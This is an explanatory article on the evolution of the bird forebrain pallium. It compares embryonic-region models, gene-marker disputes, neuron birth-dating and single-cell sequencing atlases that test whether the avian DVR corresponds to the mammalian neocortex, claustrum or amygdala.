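Researchers tell the patches apart by the transcription factor genes active in each. They treat slices of embryo with a labeled strand of RNA that binds to one gene's messenger RNA, which stains the cells where that gene is active. Most genes are active in several patches, so researchers identify each patch by a combination of genes. In both mice and chickens, for example, the dividing cells in the patch that produces the hippocampus have active *Lef1*, *Lhx2* and *Lhx9* but not *Lhx5*, according to *Combinatorial expression of Lef1, Lhx2, Lhx5, Lhx9, Lmo3, Lmo4, and Prox1*. The septum, on one side of this patch, also has active *Lhx5*, and the patch that produces the neocortex, on the other side, lacks active *Lef1*.

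For most of the twentieth century, anatomists divided the pallium into medial, dorsal and lateral regions. In 2000, Puelles and colleagues separated a fourth region in mouse and chick embryos. The gene *Pax6* is active in dividing cells all over the pallium, and *Emx1* in most of them, but in a strip next to the subpallium they found *Pax6* without *Emx1*. The strip also lacked *Dlx2*, which is typical of the subpallium, so they counted it as pallium and called it the ventral pallium. Later work added another marker, *Lhx9*, which is active in the strip's young neurons in mammals, birds and reptiles. *Dbx1* is active in the strip's dividing cells in mice but not in birds or reptiles, so a gene that marks a region in one group of animals may not mark it in another.

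The table gives the adult products of the four regions, as Jiménez and colleagues list them.

| Embryonic region | Mammals | Birds | Reptiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medial pallium | Hippocampus | Hippocampal areas | Medial cortex |
| Dorsal pallium | Neocortex | Hyperpallium | Dorsal cortex |
| Lateral pallium | Claustrum and insular region | Mesopallium | Lateral cortex |
| Ventral pallium | Pallial part of the amygdala | Nidopallium and arcopallium | DVR |

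In this scheme, no part of the bird's DVR develops from the same source as the neocortex. Researchers have found similar divisions in other animals besides mice and chicks. *Genoarchitectonic Compartmentalization of the Embryonic Telencephalon* identifies the four regions in cat embryos, and *Comparison of genes involved in brain development* reports that the genes that define these regions overlap in the same nested pattern in frogs, turtles, chicks and mice.

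The amphibian and fish evidence matters most for Karten's hypothesis. Aboitiz and Zamorano (2013), in *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins*, reason that if amphibians and fish also have the four regions, the common ancestor of the amniotes had them too. The DVR and the neocortex would then have had separate sources from the start. Karten's hypothesis could still be right if large numbers of neurons migrate from the ventral to the dorsal region in mammals, but nobody has seen this happen. The only neurons known to make this move are some excitatory neurons in mice, which enter the growing neocortex from the ventral region and disappear shortly after birth. The hypothesis could also be right if an entire territory switched from a ventral to a dorsal identity in early mammals. Aboitiz and Zamorano object that no living amphibian or reptile has an undifferentiated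 territory from which such a switch could have started.

### The claustrum and amygdala hypothesis

If the four-part model is right, the DVR corresponds to the structures that the lateral and ventral regions produce in mammals, mainly the claustrum, the insular region and part of the amygdala.

Striedter set out an early version in *The telencephalon of tetrapods in evolution* (1997). He matched the arcopallium, then called the archistriatum, with the pallial amygdala. He placed the counterpart of the claustrum higher up than Puelles later did, in what became the lower parts of the hyperpallium, and matched the top of the hyperpallium with the neocortex. He acknowledged that these matches require few changes in development but large changes in wiring. A major sensory input from the thalamus would have had to evolve twice, once to structures that develop from the lateral region in reptiles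 and birds, and once to structures that develop from the dorsal region in mammals. Karten's hypothesis has the opposite problem, since it keeps the wiring but requires the cells to change their place of origin.

Medina and colleagues argue that the adult wiring also fits the amygdala. Karten paired the nucleus rotundus of the bird's thalamus with the pulvinar of mammals. Medina and colleagues instead pair it with a smaller neighbour of the pulvinar, the suprageniculate nucleus, because both develop in the same compartment of the embryonic thalamus, while the pulvinar develops in another. In mammals, sensory input from the matching thalamic nuclei reaches the lateral and basomedial parts of the amygdala. Matching thalamic nuclei by embryonic origin therefore gives a different answer for the pallium than matching them by their place in the circuit. For hearing, this does not resolve Wang and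 colleagues' objection that field L and the amygdala receive signals from different parts of the auditory thalamus.

The match is closer in reptiles. Jiménez and colleagues compare the front, sensory part of the reptilian DVR with the lateral nucleus of the amygdala, through which most sensory signals enter the amygdala in mammals. They compare the back of the DVR, which sends fibres to the hypothalamus and striatum, with the amygdala's output nuclei. Damaging the DVR in lizards and crocodilians changed their escape behaviour and tonic immobility (going limp when caught) much as damage to the corresponding part of the amygdala does in mammals.

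However, *The proto-cortical amygdala*, a 2026 review, notes that the pallial part of the amygdala differs so much between classes of animals that exact counterparts are hard to identify, and that amphibians do not seem to have a true equivalent of the mammalian basal nuclei. The hypothesis also gives little information about function. For example, the NCL, which crows use much as primates use the prefrontal cortex, belongs to the region that in mammals produces part of the amygdala.

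### How many regions?

Even researchers who work with embryos disagree about the number of regions in the pallium, and Medina and colleagues prefer six. They point out that when biologists permanently labelled the descendants of *Dbx1*-active cells in mice, the label reached much of the pallial amygdala but not its rear. In birds, the dividing cells that produce the arcopallium have active *Emx1*, unlike those that produce the nidopallium, and a layer with few cells separates the two areas. They therefore assign the arcopallium and the rear of the pallial amygdala to a separate region, the ventrocaudal pallium.

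Their other new region, the dorsolateral pallium, lies between the dorsal and lateral regions, and they place the claustrum and insula there. The gene *Lmo3* is strongly active in the mesopallium of chicks but only weakly active in the claustrum and insula of mice. In the six-part model, the mesopallium instead corresponds to upper parts of the olfactory cortex and the tissue beneath it. So if there are six regions, the mesopallium does not match the claustrum, but the nidopallium still matches the amygdala.

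Puelles's group has also revised its model. According to *Sim1-expressing cells illuminate the origin and course of migration*, the four regions do not extend into the pallial amygdala, and other types of cortex surround the neocortex in rings. The revision makes it less clear how the nidopallium, which develops from the ventral region, corresponds to the amygdala.

Part of the disagreement is over how finely to divide the pallium. *Anatomical organization of forebrain circuits in the primate* describes the added regions as subdivisions of the older three. Puelles, Medina and their colleagues all keep the nidopallium out of the dorsal pallium. The position of the mesopallium is less settled. The neuroanatomist Mario Wullimann has proposed a four-part scheme that places it in the dorsal pallium with the hyperpallium.

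Jarvis and his colleagues reject the four-part model for birds. In *Global view of the functional molecular organization of the avian cerebrum*, they compared the activity of 52 genes in 23 brain regions and found similar profiles in cell populations above and below the ventricle. In *Molecular profiling of the developing avian telencephalon*, Chen, Winkler and colleagues (2013) followed the genes through development and concluded that each population starts as one continuous sheet, which later folds around the ventricle. If so, the border between the hyperpallium and the DVR is a fold in the tissue, and the two regions do not differ in embryonic origin.

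### The dispute over *Nr4a2*

Much of the argument about the mesopallium rests on one gene, *Nr4a2*, which marks the claustrum of mice. In 2016 Puelles and colleagues compared its activity in mouse and chick embryos and in newly hatched chicks. They concluded that the outer edge of the mesopallium is the bird's claustrum and that the rest matches the insula. They also disputed Jarvis's renaming of the lowest layer of the hyperpallium as "dorsal mesopallium", because they saw no *Nr4a2* activity in what they took to be that layer.

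Biegler, Cantin and colleagues, including Jarvis, replied in *Controlling for activity-dependent genes and behavioral states* (2021) that *Nr4a2* switches on when neurons are active. In rats, a drug that causes seizures raises the gene's activity for hours in the claustrum, the deep cortical layers and the hippocampus. If the gene responds to what an animal has been doing, two brains can differ in *Nr4a2* activity without differing in cell types.

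The researchers tested this in 12 adult male zebra finches. Each bird spent the night alone in a soundproof chamber so that its brain settled to a resting state. The researchers then killed four birds before the lights came on, four after about two hours in the light without singing, and four after the birds had sung many songs. They froze each brain within five minutes of removing the bird, before the stress of handling could alter gene activity.

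The arcopallium had high *Nr4a2* activity in every bird. In the front part of the mesopallium and hyperpallium, the gene was active in more cells after two hours of light than in the dark. In HVC, a region that controls song, singing birds had 25 times as many labelled cells as birds in the dark. The pattern also varied greatly between birds given the same treatment.

Activity does not explain all the labelling Puelles and colleagues saw, because the cells at the outer edge of the pallium, which they had called the claustrum, were labelled even in the dark. Biegler and colleagues dispute where these cells lie. They stained the same slices for *FOXP1*, a gene that marks the mesopallium, and found the cells outside the mesopallium, in the hyperpallium. The strip without *Nr4a2* turned out to be a separate layer that receives input from the thalamus, so in their view it is not evidence against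 a dorsal mesopallium.

Puelles and colleagues had studied embryos and hatchlings, whereas the finches were adults of another species. Biegler and colleagues suggest that spontaneous activity in developing circuits could also switch the gene on, but they did not test embryos. Their cell counts came from three birds per group, and the counting was not fully blind. *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns* reports strong *Nr4a2* activity in the hyperpallium and arcopallium of two one-day-old chicks, and some in the mesopallium. A gene active in so many places cannot identify the claustrum by itself. The evidence that the mesopallium originates in the lateral region doesn't depend on *Nr4a2*, but the case for matching it with the claustrum in particular is now weaker, because *Nr4a2* was the best marker for that match.

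### Dating neurons by the day they form

All of this evidence concerns where cells come from. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also examined when they form, in a study published in *Science* in February 2025. They reasoned that a circuit inherited from a common ancestor should arise in the same region and in the same order in that ancestor's descendants. The same laboratory had already found that the neurons of the cerebellar circuit form in nearly the same order across amniotes.

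The researchers dated the neurons with EdU, a chemical that closely resembles one of the building blocks of DNA. A cell takes up EdU when it copies its DNA before dividing. If a daughter cell becomes a neuron, it never divides again and keeps the label, whereas in cells that go on dividing the label thins out with each division. The researchers injected embryos with EdU on a chosen day, let the brains develop, and sliced them. A fluorescent dye that binds to EdU then showed where the neurons from that day had settled. The researchers also stained the slices for proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory neurons.

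In chicks, neurons of the pallium form between about the fourth and ninth days of incubation. The researchers injected EdU on the fourth, sixth or eighth day, with at least five chicks in each group, and compared the results with the order in mice. In mice, each new group of neurons migrates past the older ones, so the deep output layers form first, then layer 4, and finally the integrating layers 2 and 3.

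| Structure | Order in which its neurons form |
|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Output neurons first, then those that receive thalamic input, then integrating neurons |
| Chick DVR, circuits for sight and touch | Neurons that receive thalamic input first; integrating neurons mostly in the middle of the period |
| Chick field L, for hearing | Mostly late |
| Chick hyperpallium | Mostly middle and late, with no link between date and role |
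| Gecko dorsal cortex | Output neurons first |
| Gecko DVR | Neurons that receive thalamic input first |

The last neurons to form in the chick's DVR, at the level of the entopallium, settle near the midline and take no part in the sensory circuit. In the mouse cortex, the last to form are the integrating neurons of the upper layers. The chick's mesopallium, which also integrates signals, gained some neurons throughout the period of neuron formation, but most formed in the middle of it. Chen and colleagues had concluded that the mesopallium formed last. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues say the results differ because Chen and colleagues inferred timing from when certain genes became active. One of those genes, *RORB*, becomes active in the entopallium long after the neurons there have formed.

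The most surprising result came from the hyperpallium, where neurons formed on the sixth and eighth days ended up in all three stations. The day a neuron formed did not predict whether it would receive, integrate or send out signals. In the neocortex, it predicts this well. Yet almost everyone accepts that the hyperpallium and the neocortex correspond as regions. If corresponding regions can differ this much in timing, different timing in the DVR is weak evidence against a match between regions. It is stronger evidence for what Rueda-Alaña and colleagues claim about both structures, that their circuits do not match those of the neocortex. Field L is a similar complication because it and the entopallium form at different times, though both receive thalamic input in the same bird's nidopallium.

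The researchers then turned to the Madagascar ground gecko, whose pallium is less specialised than a bird's. They identified input and output neurons by tracing fibres and by staining for genes that mark these neurons in mammals. They injected EdU on days 7, 11 and 15 to track when neurons formed. In both the dorsal cortex and the DVR, the oldest neurons lay furthest from the ventricle and the youngest closest to it, the reverse of the order in mice. But in the dorsal cortex the outermost neurons are output neurons, so output neurons form first, as in the neocortex. In the DVR the outermost neurons receive thalamic input, as in the chick.

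This fits a long-standing difference between the dorsal and ventral regions, with the bird's hyperpallium as an exception. The common ancestor might have made output neurons first in its dorsal pallium, and birds might have lost that order later. But the gecko evidence comes from eight embryos (three each for the early and middle dates and two for the late one), and the researchers ran no statistical tests on it.

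### Sequencing the first neurons

Neurons that form at different times could still be of the same type, so Rueda-Alaña and colleagues measured gene activity in individual neurons of known age. They injected EdU on day 4 in chicks and day 12 in mice, when the first pallial neurons form, waited 11 days, and used a sorting machine to pick out the labelled cells. They then sequenced each cell's RNA, which shows which genes are active, and used software to group similar cells into clusters. This gave 3,123 chick neurons in eight clusters and 3,634 mouse neurons in nine, from three animals of each species.

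When researchers pooled equal numbers of chick and mouse neurons and clustered them again, the inhibitory neurons formed four clusters, none of which came mainly from one species. In four of the six excitatory clusters, more than 85% of the cells came from one species. No chick cluster had the full combination of transcription factors that identifies a cortical layer in mice.

The one clear match among the excitatory neurons was between a group of chick neurons and mouse neurons that connect different parts of the cortex. To locate the chick cells, the researchers measured the expression of 84 genes directly in slices from three chick embryos and assigned about 660,000 neurons to the clusters. The matching neurons were mostly in the mesopallium and hyperpallium, while the corresponding mouse neurons were in the deep layers of the cortex and around the claustrum and insula. This gives some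 support to the lateral region of the four-part model, and it doesn't depend on *Nr4a2*. The similar neurons in the hyperpallium fit that model less neatly, but Jarvis would expect them.

The researchers repeated the experiment with only two days between injection and sequencing. At that age the radial glia of the two species were very similar, but the excitatory neurons had already begun to diverge. Two kinds of cell that help build the mammalian cortex also seemed scarce or missing in chicks:

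- Intermediate progenitors are cells that leave the ventricle's surface and divide again before becoming neurons, which adds greatly to the upper cortical layers. The chick had few candidates, and their gene activity did not match. Jiménez and colleagues likewise found no dividing cells of this type in turtles, though their stain catches cells only in the act of dividing.
- Cajal-Retzius cells guide young neurons to their places in the mammalian cortex. The sequencing found none in the chick, whereas Aboitiz and Zamorano, reviewing older work, report that birds and reptiles have them in small numbers.

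The lineages of the neurons differ too. In mammals, a single radial glial cell can produce neurons for every stage of the cortical circuit. Researchers who labelled individual progenitors in chick embryos found that those producing the entopallium and the neighbouring nidopallium did not produce the arcopallium. So a bird needs at least two groups of progenitors, in different places, to build one DVR circuit.

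### A model of growing circuits

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also had to explain how such different building programmes could lead to such similar circuits, and they used a mathematical model. In it a matrix *J* holds the strength of every connection, so that *J*ᵢⱼ is the effect of neuron *j* on neuron *i*. The activity of a neuron is

*x*ᵢ = φ(Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ),

where φ is a curve that flattens out when the input is strong. The matrix has one block for each station of the circuit. The finished network has 4,000 neurons for the mouse and 8,000 for the chick, any two neurons have a 60% chance of being connected, and the strengths of the connections are random. The researchers simulated growth in reverse, by removing neurons at random at rates taken from the EdU data.

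A network like this can keep itself active only if its eigenvalues, numbers that describe how strongly it amplifies its own signals, are large enough. Otherwise, activity dies away. As the network grows, some eigenvalues exceed one, and irregular activity then continues without outside input, much as it does in embryonic brains. With similar connection strengths, the mouse and chick networks passed this point in a similar way.

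The researchers then swapped the birth schedules of the three stations and calculated the network's spectral energy, which rises as the wiring becomes more random. In both species, it was generally highest with the real schedules. They take this to mean that evolution tuned both programmes to the same requirements.

The model makes convergence plausible but cannot confirm it. The same result could arise if two lineages inherited a circuit and came to build it in different orders while selection preserved its function. Because the model's connections are random, it has little bearing on the columns and special cell shapes that Karten's side considers the best evidence for common descent.

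### What the authors leave open

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues say their methods cannot rule out homology. The common ancestor could already have had the circuit, and natural selection could have preserved it because it was important, while the way embryos build it changed. They consider convergence the simpler explanation, and they know of no other brain circuit accepted as homologous whose development differs so much between species. Their conclusion depends largely on the assumption that homologous circuits share a developmental programme. Other biologists call two neurons homologous if their gene activity matches, even if they formed in different places.

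The sequencing covered only neurons that formed early. Because a cell's gene activity does not directly reveal its connections, the researchers inferred each cluster's role in the circuit from its location and when its neurons formed. They are less worried about the early sampling, because two studies of the whole chick pallium, which included neurons of all ages, reached similar conclusions about the excitatory cells.

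Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also cite the lack of evidence from more distant relatives. Nobody has described a three-station circuit in the pallium of an amphibian, and later work did not confirm an earlier report of one in bony fish. This is only weak evidence for separate origins, because few researchers have traced amphibian circuits in such detail. The team expects firmer answers from studies of how axons grow and how synapses form as the circuits develop.

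## Evidence from gene activity in single cells

Almost every cell in an animal carries the same genes, but each type of cell switches on a different set. If birds and mammals inherited a type of neuron from their common ancestor, the versions in a crow and a human may still have many of the same genes switched on. Comparing gene activity does not depend on layers or tract tracing, so it seemed to offer an independent test of the rival answers about the DVR. Researchers first compared a few genes at a time, and since about 2018 they have compared thousands.

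### Choosing marker genes

Some genes are active mainly in one or two layers of the mammalian neocortex. In 2012 Jennifer Dugas-Ford and colleagues used such genes to test Karten's hypothesis. If the arcopallium is the bird's version of layers 5 and 6, the genes that mark those layers should be active in its neurons. The team found six of these genes strongly active in the chick's arcopallium.

Fujita, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues*, repeated the test with six more genes from layers 5 and 6. In mammals, the deep layers are the only part of the pallium where all six are active together, so a matching type of neuron in the chick should have all six active. In one-day-old chicks, only *NR4A2* and *CTGF* were strongly active in the arcopallium, and they marked partly different areas of it. *NEFH*, a layer 5 gene,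 was most active in the entopallium and the basorostralis, which receive input. *TOX*, also from layer 5, was most active in the mesopallium. *CTIP2* and *FOXP2* were also most active outside the arcopallium.

The two teams disagreed about one region because they had picked different genes. According to Aboitiz and Zamorano, critics had already raised this problem with the work of Jarvis's group, objecting that its list included 21 genes for glutamate receptors, which neurons need to receive excitatory signals and which may have little to do with how an embryo lays out its pallium. Staining is also limited because each slice usually shows one gene, so researchers can see that six genes are active in a region but not whether any single neuron has all six active.

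### From cells to types

Single-cell sequencing, which Rueda-Alaña's team used on neurons of known age, measures thousands of genes in each cell, so nobody has to choose a handful in advance. The usual procedure is:

1. The researcher breaks up a piece of brain and isolates whole cells or, more often, their nuclei.
2. A machine traps each nucleus in its own droplet, where a short DNA barcode attaches to every RNA molecule.
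3. The researcher sequences all the RNA together and uses the barcodes to work out which molecules came from which cell. The result is a table with a count for each gene in each cell.
4. Software clusters cells with similar counts, and the researcher locates each cluster by measuring selected genes in intact slices of brain.

Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues used this procedure to make the first atlas of cell types for the whole chicken pallium. They published it in *Science* in February 2025 as *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*. The preprint lists 91,829 cells from adult chickens, including 45,425 excitatory and 23,848 inhibitory neurons. Zaremba's doctoral thesis, *Development and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in amniotes* (2025), gives the fullest account of the methods.

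The number of cell types in an atlas depends partly on how finely researchers set their software to divide the cells. Zaremba started with too many clusters and merged any that did not clearly differ in transcription factors or in genes for neuronal function. This left 120 clusters of excitatory neurons, which the team grouped into 28 broader types. Another team, with a smaller chicken sample, sorted its excitatory neurons into eight clusters. Two atlases can therefore lead to different matches because one groups cells that the other separates.

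### Matching types across species

The chicken and mouse lineages have each duplicated or lost some genes since their common ancestor, so the simplest methods first keep only the genes with exactly one counterpart in the other species. The researcher then calculates each gene's average activity in each cluster.

Raw levels are hard to compare between species because the genes themselves and the quality of the samples differ. Maria Tosches and colleagues dealt with this in their 2018 study of reptiles by using a gene specificity index:

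index of a gene in a cluster = its level in that cluster ÷ its mean level over all clusters

Suppose a gene has levels of 8, 2 and 2 in three chicken clusters. Dividing each level by the mean, 4, gives indices of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. If the matching mouse gene has levels of 80, 20 and 20, its indices are the same, so the tenfold difference in level doesn't affect the comparison.

Each cluster now has a list of indices, one for every gene. The researcher correlates each chicken cluster's list with each mouse cluster's list. Zaremba used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. If three genes have indices of 2, 0.5 and 1.1 in a chicken cluster and 1.6, 0.3 and 0.9 in a mouse cluster, they rank in the same order in both, so the correlation is 1.

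The index depends on which cells are in the sample. If the chicken data in the example had a fourth cluster with a level of 36, the mean would rise to 12 and the first cluster's index would fall from 2 to 0.67. The gene would no longer look typical of that cluster, although nothing in the cluster had changed. The atlas team therefore sequenced parts of the mouse pallium that were missing from existing data, including the amygdala and the piriform cortex, a region that processes smell. Zaremba also found that large clusters tended to have higher correlations than small ones, and so trimmed the large ones before comparing them.

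Two other methods check the result:

- **Label transfer** starts with cells in one species that researchers have already labelled. The software looks for combinations of genes that vary in similar ways in both species and uses them to place all the cells in one shared space. Each unlabelled cell then takes the label of the labelled cells nearest to it, with a score for how well those neighbours agree.
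- **SAMap** also uses genes that have several counterparts. It links each gene to every gene of similar sequence in the other species and builds a joint map of the cells. It then strengthens the links between genes that are active in matching cells, and repeats the process with the improved links.

Zaremba scaled each method's scores from 0 to 1 and added them, so a perfect match would score 3. Zaremba also recorded whether two types were each among the other's five best matches.

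A fourth approach compares the DNA that controls genes. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that changes the activity of a gene when transcription factors bind to it. Each type of cell keeps a different set of enhancers open for binding. An enhancer's sequence can change a great deal over 320 million years, but the combination of binding sites it needs may stay the same.

In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues looked for these combinations with neural networks. They trained five networks (two on mouse data, two on human data and one on chicken data) to predict, from the DNA sequence of an open region, the type of cell in which the region was open. They then gave the mouse and human networks the 100 most distinctive open regions from each chicken cell type. If a network trained only on mouse data labels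 regions from chicken astrocytes (a kind of support cell) as astrocyte regions, the two species probably use similar combinations of binding sites in those cells.

The team also worked out which DNA letters the networks relied on. For one switch in microglia, the brain's immune cells, all five networks relied on much the same letters. In mouse cells, mutations that disrupted the predicted binding sites reduced the switch's activity, so the networks had learned something real about how the switch works.

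### The types that birds and mammals share

All these methods give consistent results for inhibitory neurons. Tosches and colleagues found the same main types in reptiles and mice, and Rueda-Alaña's team found them in chicks and mice. In the chicken atlas, nearly every inhibitory type had a clear counterpart in both mice and lizards, and the three methods produced the same pairs. Hecker and colleagues matched the main classes of inhibitory neurons in chickens and mice one to one.

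However, the same cell types can occur in very different numbers and places. One type of inhibitory neuron sits in a few tiny clusters of the amygdala in mice and in a small area near the amygdala in lizards, but in chickens it is very abundant and spreads across the whole pallium. Colquitt, Merullo and colleagues (2021), in *Cellular transcriptomics reveals evolutionary identities of songbird vocal circuits*, had already reported that the most abundant inhibitory class in two finch species is largely absent from the neocortex. Another group of inhibitory neurons, numerous in the mammalian pallium, makes up only about 6% of the chicken's. The sensory circuits of birds may look like those of the neocortex, but they contain a different mixture of inhibitory cells.

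The other clear agreement is about the hippocampus. In mammals, it has several subfields, including the dentate gyrus, where many of its inputs arrive, and neighbouring CA3. Anatomists had been unsure whether birds have either. The atlas team found a type of excitatory neuron at the inner edge of the chicken's hippocampal region that matches the dentate gyrus in mice, and beside it another type that matches CA3. Both also match neurons in the corresponding parts of the lizard cortex, which are arranged in the same order. It is less clear whether chickens have a counterpart of CA1, the next subfield. The best candidate resembles CA1, but it is more similar to the mouse amygdala, and some of its cells lie in the arcopallium.

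### The mesopallium and the deep layers

Outside the hippocampal region, the matches between excitatory neurons are weaker. The table gives the closest mammalian matches that three of the teams reported. Colquitt and colleagues studied only two song regions, HVC in the nidopallium and RA in the arcopallium.

| Bird region | Zaremba | Hecker and colleagues | Colquitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
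| Mesopallium | Claustrum; layer 6 of the neocortex | Deep layers of the neocortex | Not studied |
| Hyperpallium | Layers 4 and 5, for its input neurons | Upper layers of the neocortex | Not studied |
| Nidopallium | Piriform cortex, for its main input neurons; weak matches otherwise | Upper layers of the neocortex | Several layers of the neocortex by most genes; olfactory areas and amygdala by transcription factors |
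| Arcopallium | Amygdala; some likeness to layer 5 | Not matched separately | Layer 5 by most genes; olfactory areas and amygdala by transcription factors |

One type of neuron in the mesopallium closely matches the main excitatory neurons of the mouse claustrum. The same neurons match a part of the lizard's DVR that other researchers had already identified as the lizard's claustrum. A match in all three groups suggests that their common ancestor had this type of cell. Because the match rests on many genes, it supports Puelles's pairing of the mesopallium with the claustrum better than *Nr4a2* did.

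Other mesopallial neurons resemble layer 6 neurons. One type matches those in layer 6b, a thin sheet at the bottom of the neocortex, and turtles have a similar type in their dorsal cortex. Two other types are most like the layer 6 neurons that send fibres to the thalamus, but the match is weaker. Hecker and colleagues also found that the enhancers of mesopallial neurons were most like those of deep-layer neurons. In Fujita's chicks, all six deep-layer genes were active in the mesopallium.

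None of the older hypotheses predicted this match. Anatomists who match by wiring had paired the mesopallium with the upper layers, since both integrate signals within the pallium. Mesopallial neurons send few fibres out of the pallium, whereas some layer 6 neurons project mainly to the thalamus, which lies outside it. In the four-part model, the mesopallium and layer 6 come from different embryonic regions. Zaremba suggests that the mesopallium matches a group of neurons rather than one place. In mice, the neurons of the claustrum, layer 6b and the rest of layer 6 all form early, and they and the mesopallial neurons might descend from a set of early neurons in the common ancestor. However, Rueda-Alaña dated the chick's mesopallial neurons and found that most form midway through the period of neuron formation, rather than early.

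Puelles's group explains the resemblance differently. In a recent version of the model, some young neurons from the claustrum's region migrate into the subplate, the temporary embryonic layer from which layer 6b develops. If so, layer 6b would resemble the mesopallium because some of its cells come from the same region. One tracing study looked for this migration and found no support for it, though the study was not exhaustive.

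The team became more cautious. Its 2024 preprint described a "previously unknown homology" between mesopallial and deep-layer neurons, but the abstract in *Science* describes only similar gene activity.

The atlas also provides evidence on the disputed question of where the mesopallium ends. Mesopallial cell types extend upwards past the groove that anatomists had used as its border, into the lower layers of what many of them call the hyperpallium. Jarvis's group had already proposed counting this tissue as mesopallium, and Puelles had opposed the proposal.

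If that tissue belongs with the mesopallium, less of the hyperpallium remains to match the neocortex. At the hyperpallium's other edge, beside the hippocampal region, some neurons most resemble those of the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus. In Zaremba's comparison, only the neurons of the hyperpallium's central input layer matched neocortical layers 4 and 5 in both adults and embryos, so the match with the neocortex is secure for only part of the hyperpallium.

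### The nidopallium

Karten matched the nidopallium with layers 2 to 4 of the neocortex, whereas the four-part model matches it with the amygdala and its embryonic neighbours, including the piriform cortex.

Colquitt and colleagues tested Karten's match on song circuits. They sequenced RNA from cells in HVC and RA of adult male zebra finches and Bengalese finches and found five clusters of excitatory neurons in HVC and three in RA. They then injected backward tracers into two of HVC's targets and stained the labelled cells for each cluster's marker genes. This directly linked the neurons' gene activity to their connections, which most single-cell studies do not do.

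As Karten would expect, all three RA clusters most resembled the layer 5 neurons that send fibres out of the mouse cortex. But only some HVC neurons were closest to layers 2 and 3. Others were as close or closer to the deep layers, and those that send fibres to the striatum showed no significant likeness to layers 2 and 3. Two other sets of mouse data gave much the same results. Neurons in HVC and RA resembled cortical neurons with the same kind of target, wherever in the cortex those neurons lay.

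In the chicken atlas, the best match for the nidopallium's main input neurons was a type in the mouse piriform cortex that receives signals from the olfactory bulb. The chicken neurons also matched input neurons in the lizard's DVR, which in turn matched the piriform cortex. Zaremba therefore suggests that the neurons which now handle sight, sound and touch in the nidopallium descend from older sensory neurons in the ventral pallium. Researchers don't know whether those ancestral neurons handled smell or another sense. Most other nidopallial types had only weak matches in mice.

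In their preprint, Hecker and colleagues instead found that the gene activity of their cluster from the entopallium was closest to that of layer 4 of the mouse neocortex, and that a large cluster spanning the nidopallium and hyperpallium was closest to layers 2 and 3. They report that the enhancers also matched these bird neurons with the upper layers. But Zaremba found no neurons resembling layers 2 and 3 in chickens or turtles, and proposes that these layers first evolved in mammals.

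Some of the disagreement seems to come from the mouse data. When Zaremba compared the chicken's input neurons with a second mouse atlas from other researchers, the neurons looked most like layer 4, as Hecker and colleagues had found. When Zaremba divided the types in that atlas more finely, the chicken neurons also matched piriform neurons. A small group of piriform neurons is easy to miss if it is included in a broader type.

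Hecker's mouse and human types of excitatory neuron came from the neocortex, hippocampus, claustrum and piriform cortex, but not the amygdala. The networks could only match neurons to types in their training data, so they could not have matched a nidopallial neuron to the amygdala even if that were the correct match.

This objection does not apply to the piriform cortex, which was in the mouse data. But Zaremba's match covers only one type of nidopallial neuron and depends on how finely the mouse cells are divided into types. The evidence from adult cells tends to count against a simple pairing of the nidopallium with cortical layers, but it does not clearly establish another pairing.

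### The arcopallium

The arcopallium fits the four-part model somewhat better. Its main excitatory neurons match those of the amygdala in both mice and lizards. They also resemble layer 5 output neurons, though less strongly, which makes sense if they are the neurons that carry signals out of the DVR. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular and cellular evolution of the amygdala across species*, compared 46 cell types from the arcopallium and neighbouring areas of chickens with those of the mouse amygdala. The broad classes matched, but individual cell types tended to group with others from the same species.

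The embryonic data complicate the match. Young neurons of the chicken's arcopallium and hippocampal region have such similar gene activity that the atlas team could not separate them into two lineages, although in the four-part model they come from opposite edges of the pallium. Zaremba suggests that the two areas form one continuous zone around the back of the bird forebrain, and notes that nobody has looked for this arrangement in mammals in as much detail.

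### Alike without a common origin

Gene activity partly reflects a neuron's function. A neuron with a long axon needs genes for maintaining it, and a neuron that fires rapidly needs genes for suitable ion channels. If two lineages separately evolve neurons with the same function, those neurons may activate the same genes. This possibility weakens similar gene activity as evidence of common descent.

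In the chicken atlas, the hyperpallium and the nidopallium of adult birds share several types of excitatory neuron, although the two regions lie on opposite sides of the mesopallium. For the most abundant of these types, the team found only 15 genes that differed in activity between the two regions, and for most of the others in the same group they found none. They also compared which stretches of DNA were open. They found 3,932 differences among excitatory types in general, but none that passed their statistical test between hyperpallial and nidopallial cells of the same type. The data on open DNA came from one bird and rather few cells, so the team could have missed small differences.

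Jarvis's group had already seen this likeness in whole-tissue samples from zebra finches, and explained it by a common origin in one sheet of embryonic tissue. To test this explanation, the team sequenced 142,429 cells (the preprint's figure) from chick embryos at eight ages between day 6 and day 19, about two days before hatching. From day 8 on, they cut the pallium of at least one embryo at each age into upper and lower halves, through the middle of the future mesopallium, so they knew which side of Jarvis's proposed mirror line each of those cells came from.

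Software then linked similar clusters from one age to the next, which gave four main lineages:

- one that leads to the hippocampal region and the arcopallium
- one that leads to the mesopallium
- one that leads to the hyperpallium
- one that leads to the nidopallium

The lineages of the hyperpallium and the nidopallium stayed separate, with few cells from the upper half in the nidopallial lineage and few from the lower half in the hyperpallial one. Midway through the period when neurons form, the two lineages were no more similar to each other than to the other lineages. They then grew more similar with age, but the similarity was still incomplete on day 19. Hecker and colleagues found it well established 15 days after hatching. Zaremba proposes that the rush of sensory signals after hatching pushes both sets of neurons towards the same pattern of gene activity.

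Sequencing destroys each cell, so the team could not follow cells from one age to the next and inferred their lineages from similarity. The apparent convergence could instead come from cells migrating between the two regions. An earlier study that traced migrating neurons found no such movement up to day 14, and Zaremba's dissections found no sign of it up to day 19. Large-scale migration after that seems unlikely, because the brain already has nearly its adult form. The team did not sample the weeks after hatching, when the convergence would have to finish.

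The result supports Puelles's view of where the two regions come from and Jarvis's view of how alike they become. Critics of Jarvis had proposed this combination more than ten years earlier. Aboitiz and Zamorano reported in 2013 that these critics suspected the nidopallium and parts of the hyperpallium had separately come to use similar genetic programmes.

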